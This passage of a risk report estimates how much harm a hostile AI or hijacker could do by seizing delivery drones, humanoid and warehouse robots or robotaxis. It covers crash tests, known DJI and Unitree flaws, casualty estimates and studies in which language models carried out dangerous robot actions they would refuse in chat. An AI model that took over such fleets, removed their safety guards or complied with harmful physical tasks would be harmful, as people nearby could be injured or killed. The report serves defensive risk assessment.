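The universities then ran a larger study, partly to check their earlier results against injuries to human bodies. Arterburn, Olivares and colleagues (2021), in *UAS Ground Collision Severity Evaluation 2017-2019*, tested 16 kinds of drones and other objects weighing between 0.75 and 13.2 pounds, using crash dummies, computer models and donated bodies. Only one of the 33 high-speed drone impacts on the bodies caused an observable skeletal injury. The researchers concluded that the long-standing fatality estimates were far too pessimistic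 for drones that flex on impact.

One in 33 is about 3%, but with so few tests, the true rate for similar impacts could be as high as about 16%. Dead bodies can't show symptoms of concussion, which the researchers thought might be common in harder collisions.

But the researchers were trying to produce the worst impacts they could. David Arterburn, who led the work, said in AIN's *Minimal Consequences Noted in Drone-human Collision Study* (2019) that slight changes in the drone's angle or the point of impact reduced the potential for injury. His team found the worst cases very hard to achieve even under controlled conditions. A hijacker trying to hit moving people would presumably find it harder still.

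These results apply well to camera drones and fairly well to Wing's lighter drone. Amazon's drone weighs more than six times as much as the heaviest object in the study, and there seem to be no comparable published tests for aircraft of that size. A direct hit from Amazon's drone at full speed could very likely kill someone.

### When delivery drones crash

Amazon has twice lost a pair of drones to a shared error. In December 2024, two of its drones on test flights in Oregon misread rain as the ground, shut off their propellers more than 200 feet up and fell. DroneXL's *Amazon Resumes Drone Deliveries Days After Tolleson Crane Crash and Fire* (2025) reports that a software update had made their sensors more susceptible to rain. Amazon paused its deliveries in Arizona and Texas in January 2025.

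The Oregon crashes also show why a shutdown is more dangerous for a drone than for a car. A car that loses power usually rolls to a stop, but a drone falls. An intruder who could only turn off the motors of flying drones could therefore still hurt people.

The other pair hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona, on October 1, 2025. The investigators' account on NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site that republishes federal accident records, makes it possible to follow the error:

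- At about 6:58 a.m., Amazon's ground crew scanned the area from rooftops and saw nothing in the way.
- Between 7:30 and 8:00, workers put up a mobile crane, which the operator later estimated had been extended to about 197 feet. Amazon's planned route was at about 200 feet.
- At about 9:49, the crane operator felt a drone hit the crane.
- At 9:56, a second drone left Amazon's delivery center.
- At 9:58, it hit the crane while the operator was still dealing with the first collision.

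A battery caught fire, but nobody was hurt. Amazon's crews scanned the route only twice a day, in the morning and around midday, so its information had been wrong for about two hours. Both drones relied on that information, and neither avoided the crane by itself.

Most worryingly, the second drone took off seven minutes after the first one crashed. Either Amazon didn't yet know why it had lost a drone, or it knew and its system kept launching drones. To stop a fleet quickly, someone has to notice the problem, and here a crane operator noticed it before the company acted. Amazon resumed deliveries two days later.

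A single drone can also have an accident near homes. Flying's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* describes one that caused only minor damage, soon after the crane collisions. On November 20, 2026, an Amazon drone delivered a package in Huntington Woods, a Detroit suburb, and hit a fiber-optic cable as it climbed away. According to The Machine Record's *An Amazon Prime Air delivery drone struck a fiber-optic cable*, it lost a propeller, came down on a neighbor's roof and became tangled in power lines. Amazon reported no injuries. Betz (2026), in *Amazon delivery drone crashes onto garage after hitting cable*, reports that federal regulators have opened an investigation.

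#### Falling at random and aiming at people

It is not surprising that these crashes hurt nobody, because people take up very little of the ground. Suppose a suburb has 100 people outdoors per square kilometer, and a falling drone would hit anyone within an area of 10 square meters. The chance that it hits somebody is then

100 × 10 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.1%

so a thousand drones falling at random would hit about one person. The number would be higher over a busy shopping street, but delivery drones mostly serve suburbs with yards.

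To hit people more often than by chance, an intruder would have to rewrite the flight software so that the drone looked for people and flew at them. Hijacking a robotaxi presents the same obstacle, but each drone could strike only once. If one in ten aimed heavy drones killed someone, which is a guess, a thousand of them would kill about 100 people, compared with roughly 500 for a thousand hijacked cars. No company is known to have a thousand heavy drones in the air at once. For light drones, the injury tests suggest a much lower rate.

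### Flaws in DJI's drones and servers

Most public research on drone security concerns DJI's consumer drones. In 2023, a team from two German research centers reported 16 flaws across four DJI models. According to Ruhr University Bochum's *Security vulnerabilities detected in drones made by DJI* (2023), an attacker could change a drone's serial number, defeat the system that lets authorities track drones and their pilots, or override the software that keeps drones away from airports and prisons. The drones also broadcast the pilot's location without encryption. DJI fixed the 16 flaws after the researchers reported them.

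Some of the flaws could also have made a drone crash in flight, and an attacker might have been able to do this remotely, according to *Drone Security and the Mysterious Case of DJI's DroneID* (Schiller, Chlosta and colleagues, 2023). As with the early car attacks, making a drone fail was easier than making it do something useful to an attacker.

The built-in limits on flying near airports matter because a drone can cause major disruption without hitting anything. In December 2018, reported drone sightings closed London's Gatwick Airport for more than a day and disrupted about 1,000 flights. In January 2025, DJI replaced many of its drones' built-in limits in the United States with warnings, so an intruder there would no longer need to bypass those limits.

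A more recent flaw gives an attacker more control, but only at close range. *CVE-2026-78306*, an August 2026 entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, lists at least 15 affected DJI models. Someone within Bluetooth range could issue flight commands or disrupt the operator's wireless control and video. It is unclear whether DJI has fixed every model, and a fix protects only the drones whose owners install it. An attacker would have to be near each drone, so the flaw threatens individual pilots but does not offer a way to command a fleet.

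Flaws in DJI's servers have reached much further. Check Point Research found one in 2018 that could have let an intruder into a customer's DJI account. Depending on the services the customer used, this could have exposed flight logs, photos and a live view from the drone's camera. DJI fixed the flaw that year.

#### Seven thousand robot vacuums

In early 2026, the software engineer Sammy Azdoufal tried to steer his DJI robot vacuum with a video game controller and found that he could access other people's vacuums too. DJI's servers checked that he was a customer but didn't properly check which machines belonged to him. DroneDJ's *DJI fixes ROMO security bug that exposed thousands of homes* (2026) puts the number at roughly 7,000 devices in 24 countries, with possible access to their cameras, microphones and floor plans. Azdoufal could also drive the vacuums remotely, according to DroneXL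 (2026).

DJI sent out fixes on February 8 and 10, though a related flaw remained open for longer. DJI's *Security and Continuous Improvement* says the company had already found the problem in an internal review in late January. DJI found no evidence that anyone had misused customers' data. The flaw also affected some of its portable power stations, but none of the reports lists a drone among the affected products.

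This repeats the Nissan app case, ten years later and with moving machines. It is also a small example of AI reducing the work involved. *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Azdoufal used an AI coding assistant to study how his vacuum communicated with DJI. He was not looking for a flaw.

### Who can make a drone take off

A similar flaw in DJI's drone servers would not let an intruder launch most of its drones. Unlike a robot vacuum, which stays switched on and connected on its charger at home, a consumer drone is usually stored in a bag, often with its battery out. Before it can fly, somebody has to fit a charged battery, unfold the arms, put it somewhere open and switch it on. In flight, it normally receives commands from a handheld radio controller rather than a server.

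An intruder who controlled DJI's updates could send out harmful software and wait for owners to fly. Suppose five million drones have installed it, and each flies for half an hour a month. There are about 730 hours in a month, so the average number in the air at any moment is

5,000,000 × 0.5 ÷ 730 ≈ 3,400

These drones would be spread around the world, many of them over beaches and fields with only the pilot nearby. If one in a thousand killed someone, about three people would die. Other owners would switch on their drones later and add to the total, but many would hear the news first. The millions of consumer drones add much less to the danger than one would expect from their number, because the share that one party can command at once (*c* in the formula) is close to zero.

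Docked drones are an exception. A dock is a weatherproof box that charges a drone and opens to let it fly, and the operator can be in another city. Police departments use docked drones to view an emergency before officers arrive, and companies use them to inspect sites. If a server failed to check who owned each dock, a stranger could launch other people's drones, just as Azdoufal could drive other people's vacuums. There are far fewer docked drones than consumer drones, and most weigh only a few pounds, so they would probably be more useful to an intruder for spying than for attacks.

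Unlike consumer drones, delivery drones wait on powered pads, receive their destinations from a central system, take off without a pilot and fly beyond anyone's sight. An intruder who controlled that system could send many drones to one place. As with robotaxis, though, their software would still steer them away from collisions unless the intruder changed it too.

No one seems to have published a case of someone breaking into a delivery fleet, or a study of how well the companies protect their servers. This is only weak evidence that the fleets are secure, because researchers can't buy one of Amazon's drones and take it apart, as they can with a DJI drone that costs a few hundred dollars.

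### Crop sprayers

Spraying drones raise a different fear because they are built to spread liquid over a wide area. But a hijacker would control only the aircraft and whatever is already in its tank, which people have to refill every few minutes. If the tank holds a farm chemical, a hijacking could endanger the crew and anyone near the field, much as a farming accident could. To cause a disaster, a hostile AI would still need people to obtain something far more dangerous and load it.

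The US government had the same fear about piloted aircraft in 2001. After the attacks of September 11, crop dusters stopped flying, as did almost all other aircraft. They returned on September 14, but the government grounded them again on September 16, let them fly the next day and grounded them once more on September 23 (AIN, 2007). The FBI had found that suspected terrorists had taken an interest in the planes.

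HeraldNet's *Crop-dusters remain grounded as FBI probes possible terrorist threat* reports that Attorney General John Ashcroft told lawmakers of fears that terrorists could use the planes in a chemical or biological attack, but added that there was "no clear indication of the time or place". According to the article, the grounding affected about 3,500 agricultural aviators. The last ban ended after two days. VOA reported that it was extremely costly for the country's 2,500 crop-dusting businesses, most of them small family firms, because it came during one of their busiest seasons.

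The groundings show that a government can stop a whole class of aircraft within hours on suspicion alone. They worked because the pilots obeyed. A hijacked drone would not follow such an order, but grounding should still work on spraying drones because the crews who fill their tanks and change their batteries would obey it.

### US restrictions on foreign drones

Since late 2025, US policy has concentrated on where drones are made. On December 22, 2025, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which must approve most wireless devices before anyone can sell them in the country, added foreign-made drones and their critical components to its list of security risks, so new models can't get approval. The FCC (2025) said that national security agencies were worried about attacks and disruptions as well as surveillance and data theft. Owners could keep flying their drones, and shops could keep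 selling models already approved.

In January 2026, the FCC exempted drones on the Pentagon's list of approved models and those that count as domestic products under federal purchasing rules. Goodwin's *FCC Updates Covered List Based on DOW National Security Determination* (2026) notes that both exemptions last until January 1, 2027. Other makers can ask for individual approval, and the FCC passes their requests to the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security. By May, four drone systems had approval, all from companies outside China.

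DJI is on a separate Pentagon list of companies that allegedly support China's military. That list bars the Defense Department from contracting with DJI, and a broader ban on buying its products through third parties takes effect in 2027. In August 2026, an appeals court ordered a lower court to reconsider the listing (Godoy and Freifeld, 2026, *Chinese drone maker DJI gets fresh chance to escape Pentagon’s blacklist*). The judges found no publicly stated reason for the Pentagon's belief that DJI contributes to the Chinese defense industry. The ruling doesn't settle whether DJI's drones are safe from hijacking.

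These measures do little to protect against a hostile AI. They leave existing drones in service, and an American company's servers could be just as vulnerable as a Chinese company's. Wing, Zipline and Amazon, which run some of the best-known fleets of self-launching drones, are all American. Over many years, the restrictions might reduce the share of US drones that depend on one maker, which would limit how many an intruder could reach through a single update system.

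Software updates have been the hardest part of the policy, because putting a drone on the FCC's list also blocked changes to its software. The agency issued a temporary waiver and, on May 8, 2026, extended it until at least January 1, 2029 (Tom's Hardware). DroneXL (2026) calls this a contradiction, because the government had declared foreign drones an unacceptable risk and was telling owners to keep accepting software from the same makers.

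Despite the contradiction, the waiver is probably the better choice. Blocking updates would close one route by which DJI, or someone who had broken into its servers, could change how drones across the country behave. But it would also leave known flaws, such as the Bluetooth one, unrepaired for as long as people kept flying the drones. Most of these drones are light, and most are switched off at any given time, so a malicious update could do only limited harm, whereas anyone close enough to a drone could exploit an unrepaired flaw.

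## Assessing humanoid and warehouse robots

A humanoid robot could follow people indoors, where a car can't go and a drone can barely fly. The humanoids on sale in 2026 are probably too few, too clumsy and too limited by their batteries to kill many people, although some are strong enough to seriously injure someone. Factory arms and warehouse carriers are stronger and have killed workers, but they can't leave their buildings.

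### Weight, speed and strength

The Chinese company Unitree makes many of the world's humanoids and robot dogs. The figures for its G1 come from Dezeen's *Unitree G1 Robot*, the supplier Weston Robot and Unitree. The H1's weight and speed also come from Unitree. The other figures are approximate.

| Machine | Weight | Top speed | Running time | Load | Stairs and doors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree G1 humanoid | 35 kg | 4.5 mph | About 2 hours | 2 to 3 kg per arm | Both, in research tests |
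| Unitree H1 humanoid | 47 kg | 7.4 mph | A few hours at most | About 7 kg in a later version | Stairs |
| Figure 03 humanoid | 60 kg | 3 mph | 5 hours | 20 kg | Little independent evidence |
| Tesla Optimus humanoid | 60 kg | A slow jog | Uncertain | Uncertain | Little independent evidence |
| Agility Digit humanoid | 65 kg | 3 mph | Up to 4 hours | 16 kg | Works mostly on flat floors |
| Boston Dynamics Spot robot dog | 33 kg | 3.5 mph | 1.5 hours | 5 to 10 kg with an arm | Stairs, and doors with an arm |
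| Unitree B2 robot dog | 60 kg | 13 mph | 4 hours or more | Tens of kg on its back | Stairs |
| Warehouse carrier | 100 kg or more | 3 mph | Recharges itself | About 500 kg | Neither |
| Large industrial arm | Over 1,000 kg | Fixed in place | Mains power | 200 kg or more | Neither |

An H1 at its full speed of 3.3 meters per second has a kinetic energy of about 256 joules (½ × 47 kg × 3.3²). That is less than a jogger's at the same speed, less than twice that of a 2-pound camera drone, and about 1/700 of a robotaxi's at 30 mph.

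Humanoids can do more damage by falling on someone than by walking into them. A G1 has about 70 joules of kinetic energy at its top speed, but toppling from standing releases about 35 kg × 9.8 m/s² × 0.65 m ≈ 220 joules. Unitree's H2 Plus weighs 70 kg and stands 182 cm tall, so its fall would release about 600 joules. Switching off a humanoid could therefore hurt someone, as with a drone, because it could fall on them.

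Running away would not always work. Many people couldn't stay ahead of a robot moving at 7.4 mph for long, and few could outrun a robot dog at 13 mph. But the robot would still have to injure the person it caught.

### From painful to deadly

ISO/TS 15066, an international specification from 2016, limits how hard a robot working beside people without a fence may press on them. The limits are roughly where pain begins, at about 65 newtons on the face, 130 on the skull and 140 on the chest.

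Humanoids can easily exceed these limits. The H2 Plus's arm joints have a peak torque of 120 newton-meters, so a hand 0.6 meters from the shoulder could push with 120 ÷ 0.6 = 200 newtons. A push like this could hurt someone but would rarely kill them.

A swinging arm is more dangerous. The specification treats the body as a spring, which gives the peak force *F* of an impact at speed *v* as

*F* = *v* × √(*μk*)

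Here *k* is the stiffness of the body part, and *μ* combines the masses of the arm and the body part (1/*μ* = 1/*m*₁ + 1/*m*₂). For the skull, the specification uses a stiffness of 150,000 newtons per meter and a head mass of 4.4 kg. If the moving part of the arm weighs 3 kg, *μ* is about 1.8 kg, and the force is about 520 newtons for each meter per second of impact speed.

The arm would therefore reach the pain limit at 0.25 meters per second. To reach 4,000 newtons, a rough figure for fracturing an adult skull, it would have to move at about 8 meters per second, which is similar to the speed of a boxer's punch. The 8-meter figure is much less certain because the specification's model is meant for gentle contact.

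#### The Figure lawsuit

In November 2025, Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at the Californian humanoid maker Figure AI, sued the company. He claims that Figure fired him days after he raised safety concerns with executives (Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025)). According to Robotics and Automation News (2025), the complaint alleges that in impact tests the Figure 02 robot produced more than twice the force needed to break an adult skull, and that a malfunctioning robot left a gash in a steel refrigerator door.

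Figure says it dismissed Gruendel for "poor performance" and will discredit the allegations in court. None of the allegations had come to trial by early December 2026, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Leader spotlight* (2026).

The allegation is plausible for a robot of this size, but the force is hard to interpret without the test report. A robot produces a higher peak force against a rigid plate than against a head, because the head moves. The engineers may also have made the arm move faster than it would at work. But, as with a car's steering, a hijacker could remove a speed limit that exists only in software.

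### How robots have killed workers

Robots have killed few people so far. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) found 41 deaths in 26 years, or about 1.6 a year. The count relies on a keyword search of short accident descriptions, so it could miss deaths whose descriptions didn't mention a robot.

Thirty-four of the 41 deaths involved stationary robots, and seven involved mobile ones. At least 24 happened during maintenance, often while somebody was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. In one earlier case, a worker was removing debris from a driverless forklift when it restarted and crushed the worker. A technician in South Korea died in a similar way in November 2023, when a robot that handled boxes of vegetables seized him as he checked its sensor and crushed him against a conveyor belt.

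US deaths stayed fairly steady while annual installations of industrial robots worldwide rose from about 50,000 to 400,000. This suggests that each robot became less dangerous, although the comparison is between US deaths and global installations.

Injuries are much more common and mostly minor. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) found 1,076 claims, of which 85% involved a week or less off work. Only about 6% involved mobile robots. The robot had no power in nearly a fifth of the claims, and many of the injuries were falls or strains from lifting parts. Claims fell by about half over the period. The paper also cites another study's count of 77 severe robot injuries across the United States from 2015 to 2022.

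### Arms behind fences and carriers on flat floors

Murashov et al. observe that most industrial robots cannot sense their surroundings, so factories use fences and sensors to keep people away from them. A hijacker could make an arm swing while a technician was inside the fence, but a technician who first locks the power off is safe whatever the software does. Many of the workers in Layne's study died because the robot still had power. An independent safety controller should provide the same kind of protection, but here a padlock on the power switch is enough.

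Warehouse carriers need flat floors and usually a map or markers to follow. They can't climb stairs or open ordinary doors. Many work in areas that people rarely enter, although newer models share the floor with staff.

Multiplying the number of robots by a death rate would exaggerate the danger, because there may be far more robots than people within their reach. Amazon has about a million robots in roughly 300 buildings. If ten people are on the robots' floor in each building when an attack begins, 3,000 people are at risk, and doubling the number of robots wouldn't change that. If 1% of those people died before they could get out, the death toll would be 30. The attack could also halt a large share of Amazon's deliveries, which is probably the more realistic aim.

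### Records, videos and household chores

In August 2026, a Unitree humanoid called "Superman" beat the human record for the standing vertical jump (Yicai's *Unitree's 'Superman' Robot Smashes Human Record for Standing Vertical Jump* (2026)). A Chinese government engineer credited its motors, its light body and software that corrects its balance within milliseconds. Researchers have also taught a Unitree G1 to get up after a fall, according to Robots Asia's *Unitree G1 Humanoid*.

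These are real advances in strength and balance, but a jump on a prepared floor doesn't show that a robot can cross an unfamiliar house and open the doors. Elon Musk, whose company makes the rival Optimus, said in November 2026 that most humanoid demonstrations were staged (Müller, in *Figure AI*). His example was a robot that couldn't find an apple after somebody moved the table it was on. Figure responded five days later with a 41-second video of its robot finding the apple after a person moved the table, but the video doesn't show how often the robot fails.

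Figure's own trials are more informative. In September 2026, the company said its robot had completed 237 of 420 household tasks, or 56%, in 30 homes where it had not trained. Nobody outside Figure has tested its robots in homes.

A hijacker would need a humanoid to complete several steps in a row, such as leaving a room, opening a door, going downstairs and finding someone. If each of four steps worked 56% of the time, all four would work in about 10% of attempts (0.56^4). At 95% per step, all four would work in 81% of attempts. These steps differ from household chores, but the calculation shows why modest gains in reliability could make a humanoid much more useful to a hijacker.

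### One infected robot and the next

Security researchers have repeatedly taken full control of Unitree's robots. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) describes a 2025 flaw that allowed this, and The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) describes two later ones.

| Flaw published | Models | Range | Effect | Repair |
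|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | G1 and H1 humanoids, Go2 and B2 robot dogs | Bluetooth | Full control, able to spread between robots | Unitree said it had finished most fixes and would send them out |
| August 2026 | G1 EDU, the version for developers | Bluetooth | Full control, able to spread between robots | Server check fixed; no confirmed fix for the robot's software |
| August 2026 | G1 EDU | Local network | Full control | No confirmed fix |

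Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre told Unitree about the 2025 flaw in May, but the company stopped replying in July. The researchers published the flaw in September, with a demonstration that only restarted a robot. Makris said an intruder could also block software updates, which would stop the owner from fixing the flaw. He was worried partly because police in Nottinghamshire, England, were testing a Go2.

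So many models had the flaw because Unitree builds their software from the same code, according to the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD). The company handled the 2026 flaws better. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) reports that Unitree paid the researcher Olivier Laflamme $5,000 and fixed part of the problem on its own servers by early August. Before that, anyone nearby with a free Unitree account could have taken over a stranger's G1. Laflamme warned that an intruder could tamper with the robot's movement software and disable its collision detection.

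How far could such an infection spread? Suppose each infected robot infects an average of *R* others before its owner switches it off. If *R* is below one, the infection dies out after reaching about

1 ÷ (1 − *R*)

robots, counting the first. With *R* = 0.5, that is two. Humanoids are rare enough that most probably never come within Bluetooth range of another owner's robot, so *R* should be low between sites. It could be well above one inside a laboratory or warehouse with dozens of them. Laflamme tested the spread on only two robots in one room.

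An attack through the manufacturer's servers could reach much further, as it can with cars. The G1 accepts over-the-air updates. *Cybersecurity AI: Humanoid Robots as Attack Vectors* (Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre, 2025) found that one G1 also sent data on its battery, joints and software to servers every five minutes without notifying its operator. The paper warns that a hijacked humanoid could become a "mobile cyber-physical weapon platform".

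Their experiments support a narrower warning. They ran an AI hacking program on the robot's computer, and it mapped possible ways to attack Unitree's servers. It tried to log in and failed, and the researchers decided against a further attempt for ethical reasons. They did not make the robot attack anybody. The robot collected sound and video, but they could not confirm that it sent these to the servers. One table in the paper also lists the G1 as having no secret keys built into its software, which contradicts the paper's main finding that every unit shares such keys. Mayoral-Vilches founded Alias Robotics, the company behind the hacking program, and the paper recommends similar programs for defense.

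### When a language model moves the robot

General AI models can now operate robot arms without special training for each task. Most will refuse if a user asks in a chat for help hurting somebody, but the same models often fail to refuse when they control a robot.

*Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026) tested seven leading models on five harmful instructions. One was to stab an object, without saying that it was a doll. The others sounded like chores but could cause a fire, an explosion, an electric shock or toxic fumes. The models refused 73% of the requests in text, but only 18% to 25% when they controlled a simulated robot. On a real two-armed robot, six models refused in 18% of 612 trials where they directed the grippers. Three of them refused in 41% of 252 trials where they set the angle of each joint.

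The models did not recognize the objects in many trials, and one never recognized the doll. This may explain some of their failures to refuse, but not all of them. When given a list of the objects by Sun and colleagues, the models refused three of the chores in 172 of 210 cases if they only had to describe a plan, but never if they were moving the simulated grippers. Controlling a robot didn't always make the models less likely to refuse, though. Two Claude models agreed to every plain text request involving the doll, yet in another test they refused to stab it in most trials on the real robot.

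That test, reported in *Inspect Robots* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026), used four of the same tasks. Four of its six models usually refused to stab the doll, but none refused any of the other tasks more than 5% of the time. The two studies share several researchers and used the same type of robot, so the second is not really independent confirmation.

*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested AI models on 11 tasks where the request was harmless but something in the scene made it dangerous to carry out. The overall rate of unsafe actions rose from 14% in chat to 47% in a robot simulator. The whole increase came from three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. One of them, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, went from 2% to 80%. The three closed models showed no measurable increase.

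Alt and Sun and colleagues both tested GPT-6 Astra, so the choice of models can't fully explain the disagreement. The models Alt tested could call ready-made skills such as "pick" and "pour", and their input always included the evidence of danger. Models that must also work out where to move each gripper may be less likely to take the consequences into account. Alt also found that models had pointed out the hazard before acting in 73% of the unsafe cases, so recognizing a danger often didn't stop them.

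*AGENTSAFE* (2025) tested models of that time with 8,100 hazardous instructions and also found them highly vulnerable, and *EmbodiSafety* (2026) found safety deficiencies across sixteen models. Some robot models can't refuse because their only output is movement. A separate filter can screen their instructions, but *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026) reports that filters mostly catch blunt requests. In some tests, as many as 95% of harmful runs ended with the task completed and no warning.

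#### A hijacker can change the model

Better refusals would help against someone who can only give a robot instructions. They would do little against an intruder who fully controls the robot's computer and could replace its AI model, or if the model itself were hostile.

For this threat, the models' growing skill matters more than how well they behave. A hijacker once needed a separate program for each physical task, and a general model could remove much of that work. Leet and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra scored 33 percentage points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on four tabletop tasks, though the two models were released only about three months apart.

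These models are still slow. Each model took three to eight hours to complete a set of 80 trials, or roughly two to six minutes per trial, including resetting the robot. Someone who noticed what the arm was doing could usually walk away. Specialized movement software is much faster, but it has to learn the movement in advance.

Leet and colleagues also put a software guard between the model and the robot to reduce or block dangerous commands. Earlier researchers had to halt a test of GPT-6 Astra after its movements damaged their robot. An intruder who controls the computer that runs the guard could remove it, as with a robotaxi's onboard checks.

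### What would make humanoids more dangerous

Suppose one party controlled 10,000 humanoids, about as many as makers shipped in 2025. If a tenth were switched on near people, and one in a hundred of those killed someone, ten people would die. The one-in-a-hundred rate is a guess, but a much higher rate would be hard to justify for machines that fail at nearly half of their household chores. The rate is a fiftieth of the estimate for a hijacked car.

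Putting large numbers of robots in homes would change this more than making them run faster or jump higher. A home robot is already indoors with its owner, so it doesn't need to chase anyone or break through a door. Some of the people near it will be asleep, very young or too ill to get away. If one maker had a million robots in homes and half were switched on, the same one-in-a-hundred guess would give 5,000 deaths.

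Large numbers of humanoid robots in homes are still some way off. Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, says its factory could build about 40,000 robots a year at full rate. At that rate, building a million would take 25 years. He hopes a Figure robot will manage several hours of chores in any home by about May 2027, with sales to consumers coming later. Robots that charge themselves would also matter, because Unitree's G1 now stops after about two hours unless somebody changes its battery.

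Robots' strength will be harder to limit as they do more useful work. A robot that only folds laundry can have arms too weak to hit very hard, whatever software it runs, but one that lifts an elderly person out of bed must be strong enough to injure that person.

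## Estimating how long a hijacked fleet could keep running

A hijacked robotaxi with a full battery could drive around a city for roughly 7 to 14 hours. It would then need charging, and at present somebody usually has to plug it in. Drones and humanoid robots would run down sooner. But people's reactions would probably limit the deaths well before the batteries were empty.

### Hours on one charge

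A vehicle's range is its battery's usable energy divided by the energy it uses per mile, and its hours of motion are that range divided by its average speed. A robotaxi's computers and sensors draw power even at a red light, so slow traffic raises the energy used per mile.

Take Waymo's Jaguar I-PACE. Digital Trends gives the ordinary version a 90 kWh battery and a claimed range of 240 miles. If about 85 kWh is usable, driving takes 0.35 kWh per mile. Waymo's self-driving equipment draws about 1 kilowatt on top of that, according to InsideEVs' *Autonomous Driving Tech Is Power-Hungry. Can Modern EVs Really Handle It?* At an average of 15 mph, this adds 1 ÷ 15 ≈ 0.07 kWh per mile, so the range is

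85 ÷ (0.35 + 0.07) ≈ 202 miles

and the time in motion is

202 ÷ 15 ≈ 13.5 hours

At an average of 30 mph, the car would last a little over 7 hours.

Waymo's normal operations suggest a similar limit. In a February 2026 letter to Senator Markey, Waymo said its fleet of over 3,000 cars was driving more than 4 million miles a week. That is about 190 miles per car per day, close to the range of a full battery. If charging stopped, a fleet driving at its usual pace would run down in about a day, and many cars would stop much sooner because they wouldn't start with a full battery.

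Tesla's Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi, has a much smaller battery but should last at least as long. Electrek's *Tesla Cybercab full specs revealed* (2026) lists a 47.6 kWh battery and an efficiency of 0.165 kWh per mile. At 15 mph, the car could run for about 19 hours, or 14 if the self-driving hardware draws an extra kilowatt not included in the efficiency figure. A driverless diesel truck with 200 gallons of fuel could outlast both. At 6.5 miles per gallon, it could drive 1,300 miles, or nearly 22 hours at 60 mph.

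A delivery drone can run for far less time. If a heavy one has 2 kWh of usable energy and draws 5 kW in flight, it can fly for 24 minutes. Tesla's Optimus humanoid has a battery of about 2.5 kWh, according to 快科技's *特斯拉Optimus上岗，为CyberCab无人车充电* (2026). If walking and lifting take 500 W on average, Optimus can work for five hours, compared with about two for Unitree's G1.

These estimates count only the hours spent moving. A parked car with its computers off keeps most of its charge for weeks, so a hijacked fleet could drive for an hour, stop, and start again two days later. Officials couldn't declare the streets safe just because 14 hours had passed.

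### What else the machines need

How soon the machines would stop depends heavily on which other kind of support they lost. The entries in this table are rough judgments, except for the charging times.

| What the machine loses | Robotaxi | Delivery drone | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charging | 7 to 14 hours of driving | Under 30 minutes of flight | 2 to 5 hours of activity |
| Mobile data | Minutes, unless an intruder has changed its software | Minutes, with the same exception | At once if its AI model runs on a server |
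| Satellite positioning | Probably keeps going | Minutes, unless it can navigate by camera | Keeps going indoors |
| Map updates | Weeks or months | Days or weeks | Little effect |
| Sensor cleaning | Days, or hours in bad weather | Days | Days or longer |
| Repairs and parts | Months, or one hard crash | One crash | Weeks, or one bad fall |

A robotaxi can usually find its position by comparing its sensor data with a stored map, so it depends less on satellites than a drone does. Outdated maps would cause driving mistakes before they stopped the car. Waymo's *Emergency Response Guide and Law Enforcement Interaction Protocol* (2025) limits driverless operation to mapped and tested areas, and lists widespread snow or ice as a restricting condition. An intruder might remove the boundary from the software, but the car would probably drive worse beyond it. Dirt on the roof sensors would take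 longer to become a problem because a hose supplies them with washer fluid, and the interior wouldn't need cleaning if the car carried no passengers.

Ordinary wear would hardly limit how long a hijacked fleet could run. Tires that last 30,000 miles would take five months to wear out at 190 miles a day. Tesla designed the Cybercab to last 500,000 miles, which would take about seven years at the same rate.

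Crashes would wear out a hijacked fleet much faster. If an airbag goes off in one of Waymo's Jaguars, the car's electric motors lose power. In the Cybercab, an airbag going off also triggers an explosive fuse that cuts off the high-voltage system, according to Tesla's *Cybercab 2026+ Emergency Response Guide* (2026), and new software can't restore a blown fuse. These cutoffs would stop many cars that hit walls or other vehicles, but hitting a pedestrian often doesn't set off an airbag.

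Cutting a building's mains power would stop factory arms at once, but warehouse carriers could keep running until their batteries ran down. An attack on an ordinary connected car would usually end when the driver stopped or crashed.

### When the network goes down

Phone companies could disconnect a fleet, and robotaxi companies design their cars to stop safely when that happens. In their letters to Senator Markey, Motional and Nuro wrote that their cars bring themselves to a safe state if they lose contact. Waymo's cars can keep driving until they find a suitable place to pull over. Zoox's cars can both drive and pull over without a connection. Interiano wrote that an Aurora truck makes a safe maneuver, such as leaving the freeway, if nobody answers a request for help. But Aurora also plans for its trucks to keep operating through network disruptions.

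All these responses depend on software in the vehicle, so they help only if the intruder hasn't changed it. An intruder who can only send destinations or false advice needs a live connection. Cutting the connection would end that control, and most of the cars would then pull over or, as in Wuhan, stop in the road.

An intruder who has installed altered driving software may no longer need a network connection. The car has its own cameras, map and computer, and could follow stored instructions until its battery ran out. Cutting the network would stop the intruder from sending new orders or coordinating the cars, but it would also stop the fleet's owner from sending a repair or an order to stop. The owner should therefore try sending those before cutting the network, unless the intruder has locked the owner out of its own servers.

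It should be possible to disconnect one fleet without cutting off everyone's phone service. In 2015, Sprint blocked the route into the Jeeps while continuing to serve its other customers. Zoox's cars might be easier to isolate because they communicate with the company's remote staff over a private wireless network that only authorized devices can use. Switching off all mobile service in a city would be much worse, because people need it to call ambulances and receive warnings.

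Cutting the network would do little to stop a drone already in flight, which has to land within half an hour anyway. The effect on a humanoid robot depends on where its AI runs. The robot's own computer has to control its balance because a distant server would respond too slowly, but a large model that plans its actions may run elsewhere. Without that model, the robot could still stand and walk but might not be able to carry out useful tasks.

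### Minutes, hours and days

In the first minutes, only people who saw a car coming would react. Emergency callers would report separate crashes, and it might take a while for anyone to notice that all the cars belonged to one company. Once the police made that connection, they could send a warning to every phone in the city.

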